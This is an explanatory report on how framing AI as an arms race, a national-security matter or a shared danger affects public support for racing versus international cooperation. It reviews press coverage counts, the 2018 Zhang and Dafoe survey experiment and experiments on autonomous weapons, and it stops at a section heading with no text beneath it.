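# How AI threat framings affect support for racing or cooperation: evidence from surveys and experiments

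## The framings, the claims made for them, and how an experiment tests them

Some governments, companies and campaign groups present advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a race that one country will win, some as a matter of national defence, and some as a danger to every country. Researchers call such a description a frame, a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. Two speakers can agree on all the facts about AI and still frame it differently, because one dwells on a rival's progress and the other on the chance of losing control of the technology.

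Many people in the policy debate believe that these frames change what citizens and officials want their government to do. Two attitudes matter most for testing that belief. Support for racing is agreement that one's country should build or fund AI faster to stay ahead of a rival. Support for cooperation is agreement that one's country should make joint rules, limits or projects with other countries, rivals included. A person can hold both attitudes, wanting a bigger national AI budget and also a treaty with China, much as the United States built missiles and negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union in the same years. Researchers who measure only one attitude therefore can't infer the other from it.

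### Three frames

The arms-race frame describes AI as a contest with a rival state that one side will win. Brookings' podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) includes a clip of Doug Burgum, a member of President Trump's cabinet, saying, "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." Burgum names the rival and treats losing as intolerable, but does not say what winning would mean.

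The national-security frame describes AI as a matter of defending the country against hostile powers. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, according to Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The export controls show that this frame does not require a race, since a government may want to keep a militarily useful technology from an adversary even if it has no plan to build faster itself.

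The shared-danger frame describes AI as a possible catastrophe for all countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes Andy Burnham on AI systems that could build themselves without human control: "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Burnham named no country as the enemy in that sentence, and he proposed an international agreement as the remedy.

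These framings all appeared at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres warned that people are "increasingly handing over power to machines" and asked the leading AI countries to share what they learn about safety risks, as Xinhua reported in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Later the same day, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His reasoning, as Kovac (2026) paraphrased it in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, was that whoever masters the technology first wins. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just urged binding safety measures, which neither the United States nor China supported, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a similar appeal from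 the President of the Republic of Finland, praises the technology's potential and then warns of "serious risks to safety and security".

Politicians and executives seldom keep to one frame. Attorney General Todd Blanche combined an arms-race message with a national-security message when he said that the country must not lose the AI race and, in the same remarks, promised action against Chinese companies that steal from American ones (IANS, *US cannot lose AI race to China*, 2026). *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports similar worries from the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a senator that China was eroding America's lead. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has argued for export controls because China "could surpass us economically and militarily". Roytburg noted that in September 2026 Amodei also asked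 AI companies to slow down. To measure how a single frame affects an audience, researchers have to separate messages that these speakers usually combine.

### How common race talk was in the press

Race talk was the most common of four AI frames that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted in news coverage from 2012 to 2020. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million English-language articles from 325 news sources in the United States and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then identified the frames by keyword. An article counted towards the "AI Competition" frame if a term such as "arms race", "rivalry", "Sputnik" or "strategic advantage" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

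| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of 2020 AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work (AI replaces human labour) | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush (AI creates vast wealth) | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots (weapons that choose their own targets) | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The competition frame was by far the most common of the four, but it appeared in just over 1% of AI articles. All four frames together appeared in 3,207 articles, or 2.6%. Much of the remaining coverage was ordinary business reporting. The competition frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, fell, and then levelled out.

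The count is a rough measure of the arms-race frame as defined above. It is inflated because it includes commercial rivalry as well as rivalry between states, and because the largest single source of competition articles was PR Newswire, a distributor of press releases, with 380. But the 20-character window lowers the count, since it misses articles that discuss AI in one sentence and Chinese ambitions in the next. Nothing in the study matches the shared-danger frame well. The closest is Killer Robots, whose search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". The series also ends two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show current coverage.

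Imbrie and colleagues also warned that press coverage that consistently frames AI as a competition could undermine work on common AI standards and joint safety testing. They may be right, but a count of articles cannot show this because it doesn't measure what readers thought before or after reading them.

### What people claim the frames do

The best-known warning comes from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished an actual race to develop AI from the story that there is one, which other writers often treat as the same thing. They considered the risks of both, including an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance and a higher chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to frame the development of powerful AI that might encourage collaboration.

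Others have since explained how the race framing alone could do harm. A 2019 article in *Foreign Affairs*, summarised by the Washington defence think tank CNAS (2019), argues that the real danger to a country is that the perception of a race will push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country will fall behind. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, adds that talk of a race divides people into in-groups and out-groups and harms dialogue between research groups. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to an essay collection from the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge think the framing is powerful because it becomes self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

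These warnings imply that talk of an AI race would raise public support for racing and lower support for cooperation, and that talk of shared danger would do the opposite.

For race talk to be self-fulfilling, it has to move opinion, opinion has to move policy, and the rival government has to notice and respond. A survey of citizens provides evidence only on the first step. The evidence for the last step is weak and mostly anecdotal. For example, the US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

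David Edelman, a former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast that race talk in the United States looks more like "a rationalization of policy" than the motive for most of it. If Edelman is right, a government that dropped the language would go on doing much the same things. The language could still matter for winning public consent, and campaigners behave as though it does. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) describes policy actors promoting frames strategically, with AI's economic, geopolitical and ethical sides the most prominent. According to Transformer, opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Their spending shows that they expected the message to work, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

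International relations scholars use the term "securitization" for the process by which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts this, which opens the way to measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the Washington version to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

### Why talk of danger might feed the race

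Describing AI as a shared danger is predicted to increase support for cooperation, but it could plausibly increase support for racing instead. People who come to believe that AI is powerful enough to be catastrophic may conclude that their own side should have it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reasoned this way in a widely read 2024 essay. He warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of chips and power plants to beat China.

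Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why the same premise can support opposite conclusions. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that is a reason to race for it. But a technology that powerful also makes the race extremely dangerous, since it invites war between great powers and leaves less room to keep the system under control. They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back provided the other does too. Each side's choice then depends heavily on what it believes about the other, so a message about the rival's intentions could matter as much as a message about the technology.

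Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise argue that racing is against everyone's interest, partly because they doubt that the winner would dominate the losers. These arguments concern what states ought to do, and ordinary people or officials may not follow them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects that some officials would not, and suggests that they could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

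Whether an audience favors racing or cooperation probably depends on the kind of danger it has in mind. Building AI first looks like protection to people who fear that a hostile government will misuse it, but it protects no one from a system that nobody can control. If a text describes AI only as potentially catastrophic, readers have to infer the danger themselves. An experiment with such a text might find more support for racing, more for cooperation, or no average change because some readers moved each way.

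### What an experiment can show that a poll cannot

An ordinary opinion poll asks everyone in a sample the same questions, so it can't show whether a framing changed their opinions. Suppose a poll finds that people who think of AI as a race with China also want the government to build AI faster. The race framing may have produced that opinion. But people who already distrust China may seek out news that talks of a race, party loyalty may produce both views, or politicians may have picked up race language because voters already liked it. The poll results would be the same in every case. Polls that make people choose between AI safety and a lead over China have the same limitation.

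A survey experiment avoids the problem by controlling who reads what. Suppose a computer randomly assigns each of 1,000 people to read either a paragraph calling AI a race with China or a neutral paragraph about AI. The people who read the neutral paragraph are the control group. Everyone then rates, from 1 to 5, how far they agree that their country should build AI faster. Random assignment means the two groups should be alike on average in party, age, news habits and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If the race group averages 3.6 and the control group 3.4, the estimated treatment effect is 0.2 points. A 2018 experiment on the US public tested messages about a US-China AI arms race this way.

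The treatment effect is always relative to what the control group read. A race text may seem to have a large effect when compared with a shared-danger text and a small one when compared with a neutral text, and the first comparison cannot show which of the two texts caused the difference. The wording of the treatment also needs care, because a paragraph stating that China is already building some system may tell readers a fact they didn't know, rather than stress one side of facts they already had. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a methods supplement from a group that studies public communication, describes researchers brainstorming metaphors, values and issue frames, then taking the list to advisers and partner organisations before any testing. That procedure helps to produce messages that campaigners could use, but a researcher who wants to isolate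 one idea may need blunter texts that differ in a single respect.

Random assignment makes the groups alike only on average, and in any one study luck will leave some gap between them. The smaller the groups, the bigger that gap tends to be. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is roughly

$$2.8 \times \sigma \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. The term σ√(2/*n*) is the standard error, the typical size of the chance gap between two group averages. The 2.8 is the sum of two numbers. An estimate must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the usual 5% test, under which a text with no effect at all would raise a false alarm one time in twenty. A further 0.84 ensures that a real effect of this size passes the test in 80% of studies, a level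 that researchers call 80% power.

With 20 people per group the formula gives about 0.89 standard deviations, and with 500 it gives about 0.18. If answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1, the larger study can detect a shift of 0.19 points, so the 0.2 in the example is just large enough. The smaller study can detect only shifts of almost a full point or more. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, the figures are about 44 percentage points for 20 people per group and 9 for 500. A paragraph of text rarely shifts opinion by 44 points, so a study with 20 people per group that finds "no significant effect" rules out very little.

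Small studies can also overstate an effect. With 20 people per group, an estimate must exceed about 0.62 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction will be at least three times the true effect.

Comparing effects between kinds of people requires even larger samples. Suppose half of each group of 500 are Republicans and half are Democrats, and the question is whether a race text moves one party more than the other. The smallest detectable difference doubles, to about 0.35 standard deviations. Officials are hard to recruit, so comparing them with citizens is even more difficult. With 500 citizens and 20 officials in each group, and a similar spread of answers, the treatment effects in the two populations would have to differ by about 0.9 standard deviations for a study to detect the difference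 reliably. Adding thousands more citizens would barely lower that figure.

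## The 2018 experiment on messages about a US-China AI arms race

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports the most direct test of whether talk of an AI race changes what the public wants. Baobao Zhang was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. The experiment was part of a long survey of American attitudes to AI that the polling firm YouGov conducted from 6 to 14 June 2018. YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults and selected 2,000 to match the population on gender, age, race and education. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to choose analyses afterward to get a significant result.

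### What people read and what they answered

Everyone began with the same short text. It told them that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and the like. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three continuations, chosen at random:

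- The nationalist article (505 people) described military and technology leaders who want the government to put far more money into AI, so as to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project and thought it was on a path to "getting there first".
- The war-risk article (493 people) warned that both countries, in their hurry, might deploy military AI that they could not understand or control, and that an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk calling national competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three".
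- The common-humanity article (492 people) repeated the war-risk warning word for word but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He thought AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization", and also that researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

The nationalist article combines the arms-race frame with the national-security frame. The common-humanity article comes closest to the shared-danger frame. The war-risk article is harder to place because it describes an existing race but presents the race itself as the danger.

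Everyone then rated two statements, in random order. The investment statement was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The cooperation statement was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China to avert the dangers of a race, even though this "requires giving up" some American advantages. The questionnaire's examples of investment were more research money for the military and universities, and its examples of cooperation were joint work between laboratories and common safety standards.

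Including a downside in each statement was a good idea, since people will agree to almost anything that seems to have none. But the downsides aren't equal. Cooperation "requires" a sacrifice, while investment only "may" make the race worse, so similar levels of agreement wouldn't show that Americans like the two policies equally. The investment statement also covers only military AI, so a person who wants American companies to beat Chinese ones but dislikes AI weapons could reasonably disagree with it.

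### The results, and what "27%" means

The table gives the weighted share of each group that agreed with each statement and the average answer on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Each "don't know" counts as the overall average, as in Zhang and Dafoe's analysis.

| Group | Agree: invest in military AI | Average | Agree: cooperate with China | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
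| Control | 49% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
| War-risk | 46% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common-humanity | 50% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

Zhang and Dafoe found only one statistically significant treatment effect. The war-risk article lowered agreement with military investment, a drop they report as 27%.

The 27% figure compares the drop in the average answer with its starting value. The average fell from 0.61 to 0.45, a drop of about 0.17 points before rounding, which is 27% of 0.61. This doesn't mean that support fell by 27 percentage points or that a quarter of supporters changed their minds. The percentage also depends on where the scale puts its zero. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of about 5%.

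In the table, 46% of people who read the war-risk article agreed with military investment, compared with 49% of the control group. Strong agreement was also lower (18% against 23%), and disagreement was higher (20% against 14%). Zhang and Dafoe write in their summary that the message "slightly decreases" support, which is a fairer description than the 27% figure.

Without survey weights, the answer counts in the appendix give a drop of 0.19 points, with a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.33. The interval excludes zero but is compatible with an effect anywhere from barely noticeable to moderate.

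The result may also be a false positive. Comparing each of the three articles with the control group on two statements makes six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% test. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.8%. Zhang and Dafoe applied it to other sets of questions in the same survey. The unweighted war-risk estimate just passes this stricter test, with a p-value of about 0.7%, but the weighted estimate of −0.17 probably does not. The finding is therefore decent evidence that the article had an effect, but weak evidence about the size of that effect.

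The other five comparisons do not establish that the articles had no effect. By the formula in the previous section, a study with about 500 people per group can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.2 points or more. On the weighted figures, agreement with cooperation was about 0.05 points higher with the war-risk article and about 0.04 points higher with the common-humanity article. These results are consistent with a true effect of either zero or 0.1 points.

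Only the nationalist article's estimated effects ran opposite to the expected direction. The article argued vividly for staying ahead of China and included an official's warning, but Zhang and Dafoe's participants who read it supported military investment slightly *less* than the control group did, by 0.08 points weighted and 0.12 unweighted. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the estimates make it unlikely that the article raised support by even 0.1 points. This is evidence against the view that talk of a race makes the public want to race.

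### Why the nationalist article may have failed

The most likely explanation is that the control group had also read that an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding an argument for winning to that news, not the effect of the news itself. If the news alone makes people want military investment, it would have raised support in all four groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

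Other parts of the questionnaire made the groups even more alike. Both outcome statements mention an arms race, and everyone read in the investment statement that spending might make the race worse, a mild version of the war-risk article's argument. Earlier, 766 of the 2,000 respondents had rated how likely a US-China arms race was to affect people in the next ten years. Zhang and Dafoe's null result for the nationalist article is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the arms-race frame itself. It does suggest that politicians gain little by repeating the message to people who have already heard it.

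The war-risk result also shows only how a warning affects people who have just learned that a race is under way. People who have never thought about an AI race might react less, because they have no race in mind to be warned against. Or they might take the warning as news that China is building dangerous weapons, and want the US to keep up.

A second possible reason for the failure is that respondents already knew China was strong in AI. Zhang and Dafoe asked half the sample to rate American AI research against that of other industrialised countries, and the other half to rate China's.

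| Rating | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the world | 10% | 7% |
| Above average | 36% | 45% |
| Average | 26% | 17% |
| Below average | 5% | 4% |
| Don't know | 23% | 27% |

The top two rows add up to 46% for the United States and 53% for China. The average for the United States was 0.08 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3 (standard error 0.03), so the gap is small but probably real. Zhang and Dafoe thought the public underestimated both countries, which led the world by most measures. At a major AI conference in 2017, for example, 34% of the researchers presenting papers had an American affiliation and 23% had a Chinese one. Zhang and Dafoe worried that exaggerating China's abilities could add to tension between the two governments, and they suggested testing the effect of accurate information. Their experiment didn't test this, because the nationalist article presented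 an official's alarm rather than a measured comparison.

Opinion may also differ more by party now than in 2018. In a June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats called it important for the US to be the AI leader (Pew Research Center, 2026). A nationalist message could push the two parties in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. The 2018 sample was too small to check this well. It had 470 Republicans, about 118 per group, which was enough to detect a shift of 0.4 points but not one as small as the war-risk effect.

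### Musk's warning and Hawking's

The war-risk and common-humanity articles open with the same paragraph about uncontrollable weapons and nuclear escalation, and differ only in their closing quotation. Yet in the weighted results, the version quoting Musk lowered support for military investment by 0.17 points, while the version quoting Hawking lowered it by 0.01.

One possible theory is that Musk blames competition between nations, which gives readers who believe him a reason to want less of it. Hawking warns about AI in general and then offers hope, so readers who believe him may conclude only that somebody, perhaps the Pentagon, should manage the technology well. If this theory is right, campaigners who want less racing should criticize the race rather than the technology.

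The experiment can't establish this, because the quotations differ in too many ways. People may trust Musk, an entrepreneur, more or less than Hawking, a physicist. Musk mentions a world war, while Hawking speaks of civilisation and, unlike Musk, ends on an upbeat note. The nationalist article has the same problem, because its message comes from an anonymous official. Musk has also become a far more partisan figure since 2018, so the same words from him might now affect different people.

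It is unclear whether the two articles had different effects. Only one had a statistically significant effect, but testing for a difference requires comparing the articles directly. In the raw counts, they differ by 0.11 points with a standard error of about 0.07, a gap that chance could easily produce. The weighted gap is larger, at about 0.16 points, and close to the threshold for statistical significance.

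If the difference between the two articles is due to chance, the best estimate of the shared warning's effect is the average of their effects, a drop of about 0.09 weighted points. That is half the headline effect, and with a standard error of around 0.06, the true effect could be zero. Anyone who cites only the report's "27%" is in effect choosing the more successful of two nearly identical messages.

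Neither article increased support for military AI. This is weak evidence against the worry that talking about danger encourages racing, though the estimate for the common-humanity article is still compatible with a rise of about 0.1 points.

### Support for racing and support for cooperation are nearly unrelated

The most useful result for later research is that people's support for military investment was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating with China. Zhang and Dafoe found a correlation of −0.05 between the two answers. If people saw racing and cooperating as opposites, those who agreed with one statement would tend to reject the other, and the correlation would be strongly negative, closer to −1.

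To illustrate the point, they write that 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment, which can't be right as worded. About 48% of the whole sample favoured investment, so if only 29% of cooperation supporters did, two thirds of everyone else must have, and the correlation would be clearly negative. The 29% makes sense as the share of respondents who agreed with both statements. If the two answers were unrelated, that share would be about 24% of the full sample, or 31% of people with an opinion on each. On that reading, something like half of cooperation supporters must have backed military investment as well.

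Researchers therefore have to ask about the two attitudes separately. A question that makes people choose between beating China and working with China would make the public look divided, when many people want both. Researchers also can't infer a message's effect on one attitude from its effect on the other. For example, the war-risk article noticeably reduced support for military investment, but its estimated increase in support for cooperation was too small to distinguish from zero.

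Zhang and Dafoe also thought that readers of the war-risk article were more likely to treat the two policies as mutually exclusive. The correlation between support for the two policies was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group. With about 500 people in each group, chance would often produce a gap this large.

The meaning of the near-zero correlation is less clear. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang said that respondents "don't seem to understand that there's a trade-off". When the interviewer asked whether respondents had misunderstood or hoped to have both, she said the question needed further investigation. Respondents may well have understood, since governments can arm and negotiate at the same time.

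The survey method could also hide a real tension. Some respondents agree with whatever statement they see, so some who appear to want both policies may not. Their answers push the correlation up, while careless answers from others pull it towards zero.

Zhang and Dafoe nevertheless concluded that communicating the dangers of a race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". They proposed longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos, arguing that military spending makes cooperation less likely. The experiment didn't test whether this would work, because none of its articles made that argument.

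Respondents were also not very confident that cooperation would succeed. Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely the US and China were to manage cooperation on five AI problems, with each person rating three. The average likelihood was highest, at 48%, for making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. It was lowest, at 40%, for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. Stopping cyber attacks, banning lethal autonomous weapons and protecting workers who lose their jobs to automation fell in between. About half of Americans wanted their government to work hard at cooperating with China, even though the average estimate of success was below 50% on every topic. These questions come straight after the experiment in the printed questionnaire, so the talk of an arms race may have made respondents more pessimistic.

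### Whether anyone has repeated it

No one seems to have repeated the experiment exactly. Doing so would be easy, because the original report includes every word respondents saw and, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, the data and analysis code are public.

In a later talk, *How social science research can inform AI governance*, Zhang described plans to run a new wave of the survey in the US, the EU and China at the same time. She also criticised people who "drum up a potential AI arms race", mainly because researchers who care only about winning might ignore safety. A survey of the public cannot test that concern, because it is about the people building AI.

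Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed experiments on autonomous weapons, including some from 2015 in which news of foreign programmes did raise support. She called for tests of other messages and tests on people outside the US. She mentioned no repeat of her own experiment. The wider field has the same gap. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of 218 studies and still found too few good ones that track opinion over time.

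Informal work has not filled this gap. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment on 42 people from a chat channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a popular topic. About half first imagined being the US president on the day China achieves an AI breakthrough. All participants then estimated the probability of four cooperative steps between the two countries. The experiment measured forecasts rather than preferences, the participants were an unusual group, and with about 21 people in each half, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

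The 2018 estimates are therefore the only ones available, and they predate ChatGPT, the American export controls on advanced chips and most of the public argument about AI and China. A replication designed to detect an effect of 0.1 points would need about 1,900 people in each group. It would also need a control group that reads nothing about a race.

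## Experiments that tell people a rival is building AI weapons

Americans who learn that another country is already developing AI weapons become more willing to have their own country develop them. *AI on the Battlefield?* reports this result from an experiment within a survey of 2,500 people in the United States. The experiment covered lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person making the decision. Some respondents were told that another country was already developing these weapons, which raised support for them whether that country was a rival or an ally. It didn't change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

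By contrast, Zhang and Dafoe's article about staying ahead of China didn't raise support for military AI. Two differences between the studies may explain this. Everyone in Zhang and Dafoe's study had read about the race, whereas the weapons experiment varied whether people were told that a rival was building AI weapons. Zhang and Dafoe's article also mostly argued for spending more money, and readers can reject an argument, whereas a foreign weapons programme changes what happens if the United States holds back. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because nobody should have them may change their mind once another country has them.

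### Why news about allies also works

*AI on the Battlefield?* concludes that security concerns can override opposition to a taboo weapon. That is a reasonable explanation for the response to rivals, because an enemy with autonomous drones could attack American soldiers, and having similar drones might deter it. But fear of attack can't easily explain why news about allies also raises support, since an ally with the same drones poses no obvious threat to Americans.

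The simplest alternative explanation is that people want their country to keep up with others. Those who think the United States should be the strongest military power may dislike coming second to anyone, friend or enemy. In the same survey, people with favourable views of American hegemony, militarism or AI in general were more likely to support the weapons, as were people who perceived competition from other countries. The link with hegemony fits this explanation, but these are only correlations, and someone who already likes the weapons may be quicker to notice foreign competition.

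News that an allied democracy is building autonomous weapons might also weaken the taboo against them. Respondents may infer that a government with values like their own considered the moral objections and rejected them, which they could not infer from an enemy's programme.

Or respondents may treat the ally's decision as evidence of danger, assuming that the ally's government knows something about what hostile countries are building. If so, fear would explain both effects.

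Researchers could compare how much news about rivals and news about allies change opinion. If the effects are equal, hostility adds little, but if news about rivals has a much larger effect, the difference is a rough measure of fear. A sharper test would tell some people that an ally has renounced AI weapons. People who take moral cues from allies should then become more opposed to the weapons, while people who only want to keep up would have no reason to react.

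Better relations with China should reduce Americans' support for building AI weapons if they mainly fear a hostile power, but may do little if they mainly want to keep up.

### Why support for limits doesn't fall

The experiment did not find that information about a rival reduced support for a treaty, even though such information may lead people to ask why their country should restrain itself when others are already building. However, if the researchers divided 2,500 people evenly into rival, ally and control groups, they could reliably detect only a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations or more, which is 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly. They could easily have missed a fall of three percentage points, but probably not a very large one.

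Other surveys suggest that support for limits was also high enough to fall considerably. In *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults and found that 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with inspections by a UN agency. Support had been 81% in 2024, according to the group's summary, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

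Those respondents had already read the case against the treaty. It warned that countries that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, would gain an advantage: "We should not tie our arm behind our back." It also argued that autonomous weapons would be more accurate and would keep soldiers safer. Sixty percent of respondents found this case convincing, yet 74% favoured the treaty, so at least 34% must have found the case against a ban convincing and still wanted one. Because everyone read the same arguments, the survey can't isolate the effect of the warning about non-signers.

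A treaty with inspections would restrain the rival too, so a rival's weapons programme is a reason to want limits as well as a reason to build. Some participants in the experiment may have become more supportive of limits for this reason, while others gave up on treaties altogether. These reactions would cancel out in the average.

Many people may also want AI weapons held in reserve but not used. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, and 21% favoured deployment (ITIF, 2026). In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a March survey of 2,200 adults for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 57% disagreed that AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life in war, and 29% agreed. A person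 who favours research without deployment could easily respond to a foreign programme by supporting development while still supporting limits on use. If a survey asks only about development, researchers can't distinguish this person from someone who also wants the weapons deployed.

The result means a government can probably cite a rival's programme to win support for building weapons without losing much support for negotiations. The same news doesn't seem to hurt treaty campaigners, but the experiment gives no evidence that it helps them.

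### Horowitz's experiment and the dispute over public conscience

The claim that an external threat raises support for these weapons goes back to experiments that Michael Horowitz, then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published in *Research & Politics* in 2016. He was responding to a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Carpenter reported the results in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Fifty-five percent of respondents opposed the weapons, nearly 40% strongly, while 26% favoured them. Fifty-three percent supported a new campaign for a ban.

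Horowitz first asked a version of her question without any context and got a similar answer, with 48% opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Other participants read some context with the question, for example that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or that they would be more effective than the alternatives. He also tested news of foreign programmes. Horowitz (2016) wrote in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, with necessity "defined in several different ways". He made a stronger claim in a talk, reported in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*), saying that people's moral "qualms go away" when adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology.

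Framing a situation as important for national security might raise support for autonomous weapons even without any mention of a rival's programme or a race. In *Adopting AI* (2023), which draws on surveys from 2018 and 2020, average support for these weapons was 2.03 in general and 2.31 in a situation of high importance for US national security.

Carpenter disputed what Horowitz inferred from his results, and they disagreed partly about the Martens Clause. The clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, refers to "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch had cited it in arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons. Horowitz concluded that public opposition to the weapons depended on context, so it was too early to say that this opposition meant they violated the clause.

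Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that a survey can't measure conscience by first giving people reasons to set it aside. If researchers tell respondents that torture works and a bomb is about to go off, more of them will accept torture, but this doesn't show that they have no moral objection to it. She thought researchers should ask a neutral question and then let people explain their answers. When she did this, supporters overwhelmingly talked about protecting American military assets, while opponents tended to cite moral and ethical principles.

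She also thought the experiment was one-sided because nobody in it read about weapons that malfunctioned, killed civilians or made war more likely, although her own respondents had raised such worries. She cited research in which willingness to use nuclear weapons depended greatly on how many civilians would die, and said an earlier nuclear study had not measured this. A reader who largely agreed with her corrected this last point in a comment. Participants in the earlier study had read that a nuclear strike would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians and a conventional one only 100, but that the nuclear strike was twice as likely to destroy its target. Of those participants, 39% preferred the nuclear strike.

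Horowitz answered that he wanted to know how politicians' likely arguments would affect opinion on a subject most people have hardly considered, and that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He denied that the design was biased, noting that some participants had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He had left out a version in which they were definitely worse because Carpenter had already established that people were opposed, and he expected that version would only increase the opposition. Carpenter replied in a comment under Horowitz's post that she objected to his asking people "to turn their consciences off long enough to answer", not to survey experiments as such.

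Carpenter's legal argument is stronger, because what people will accept under threat is not the same as what they think is right. But Horowitz's method is the right way to learn whether threat messages change what people say they want. Carpenter's complaint about one-sidedness still matters, because his experiment measures the effect of an unanswered threat message. In a real debate, opponents of the weapons would talk about malfunctions and dead civilians.

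The open-ended answers Carpenter collected also suggest that the effect is limited, because news of a rival's programme strengthens concerns about military security, which supporters already have, but doesn't address moral objections. If so, the news should mainly persuade people who were unsure or only mildly opposed.

### The Gallup survey asked a conditional question

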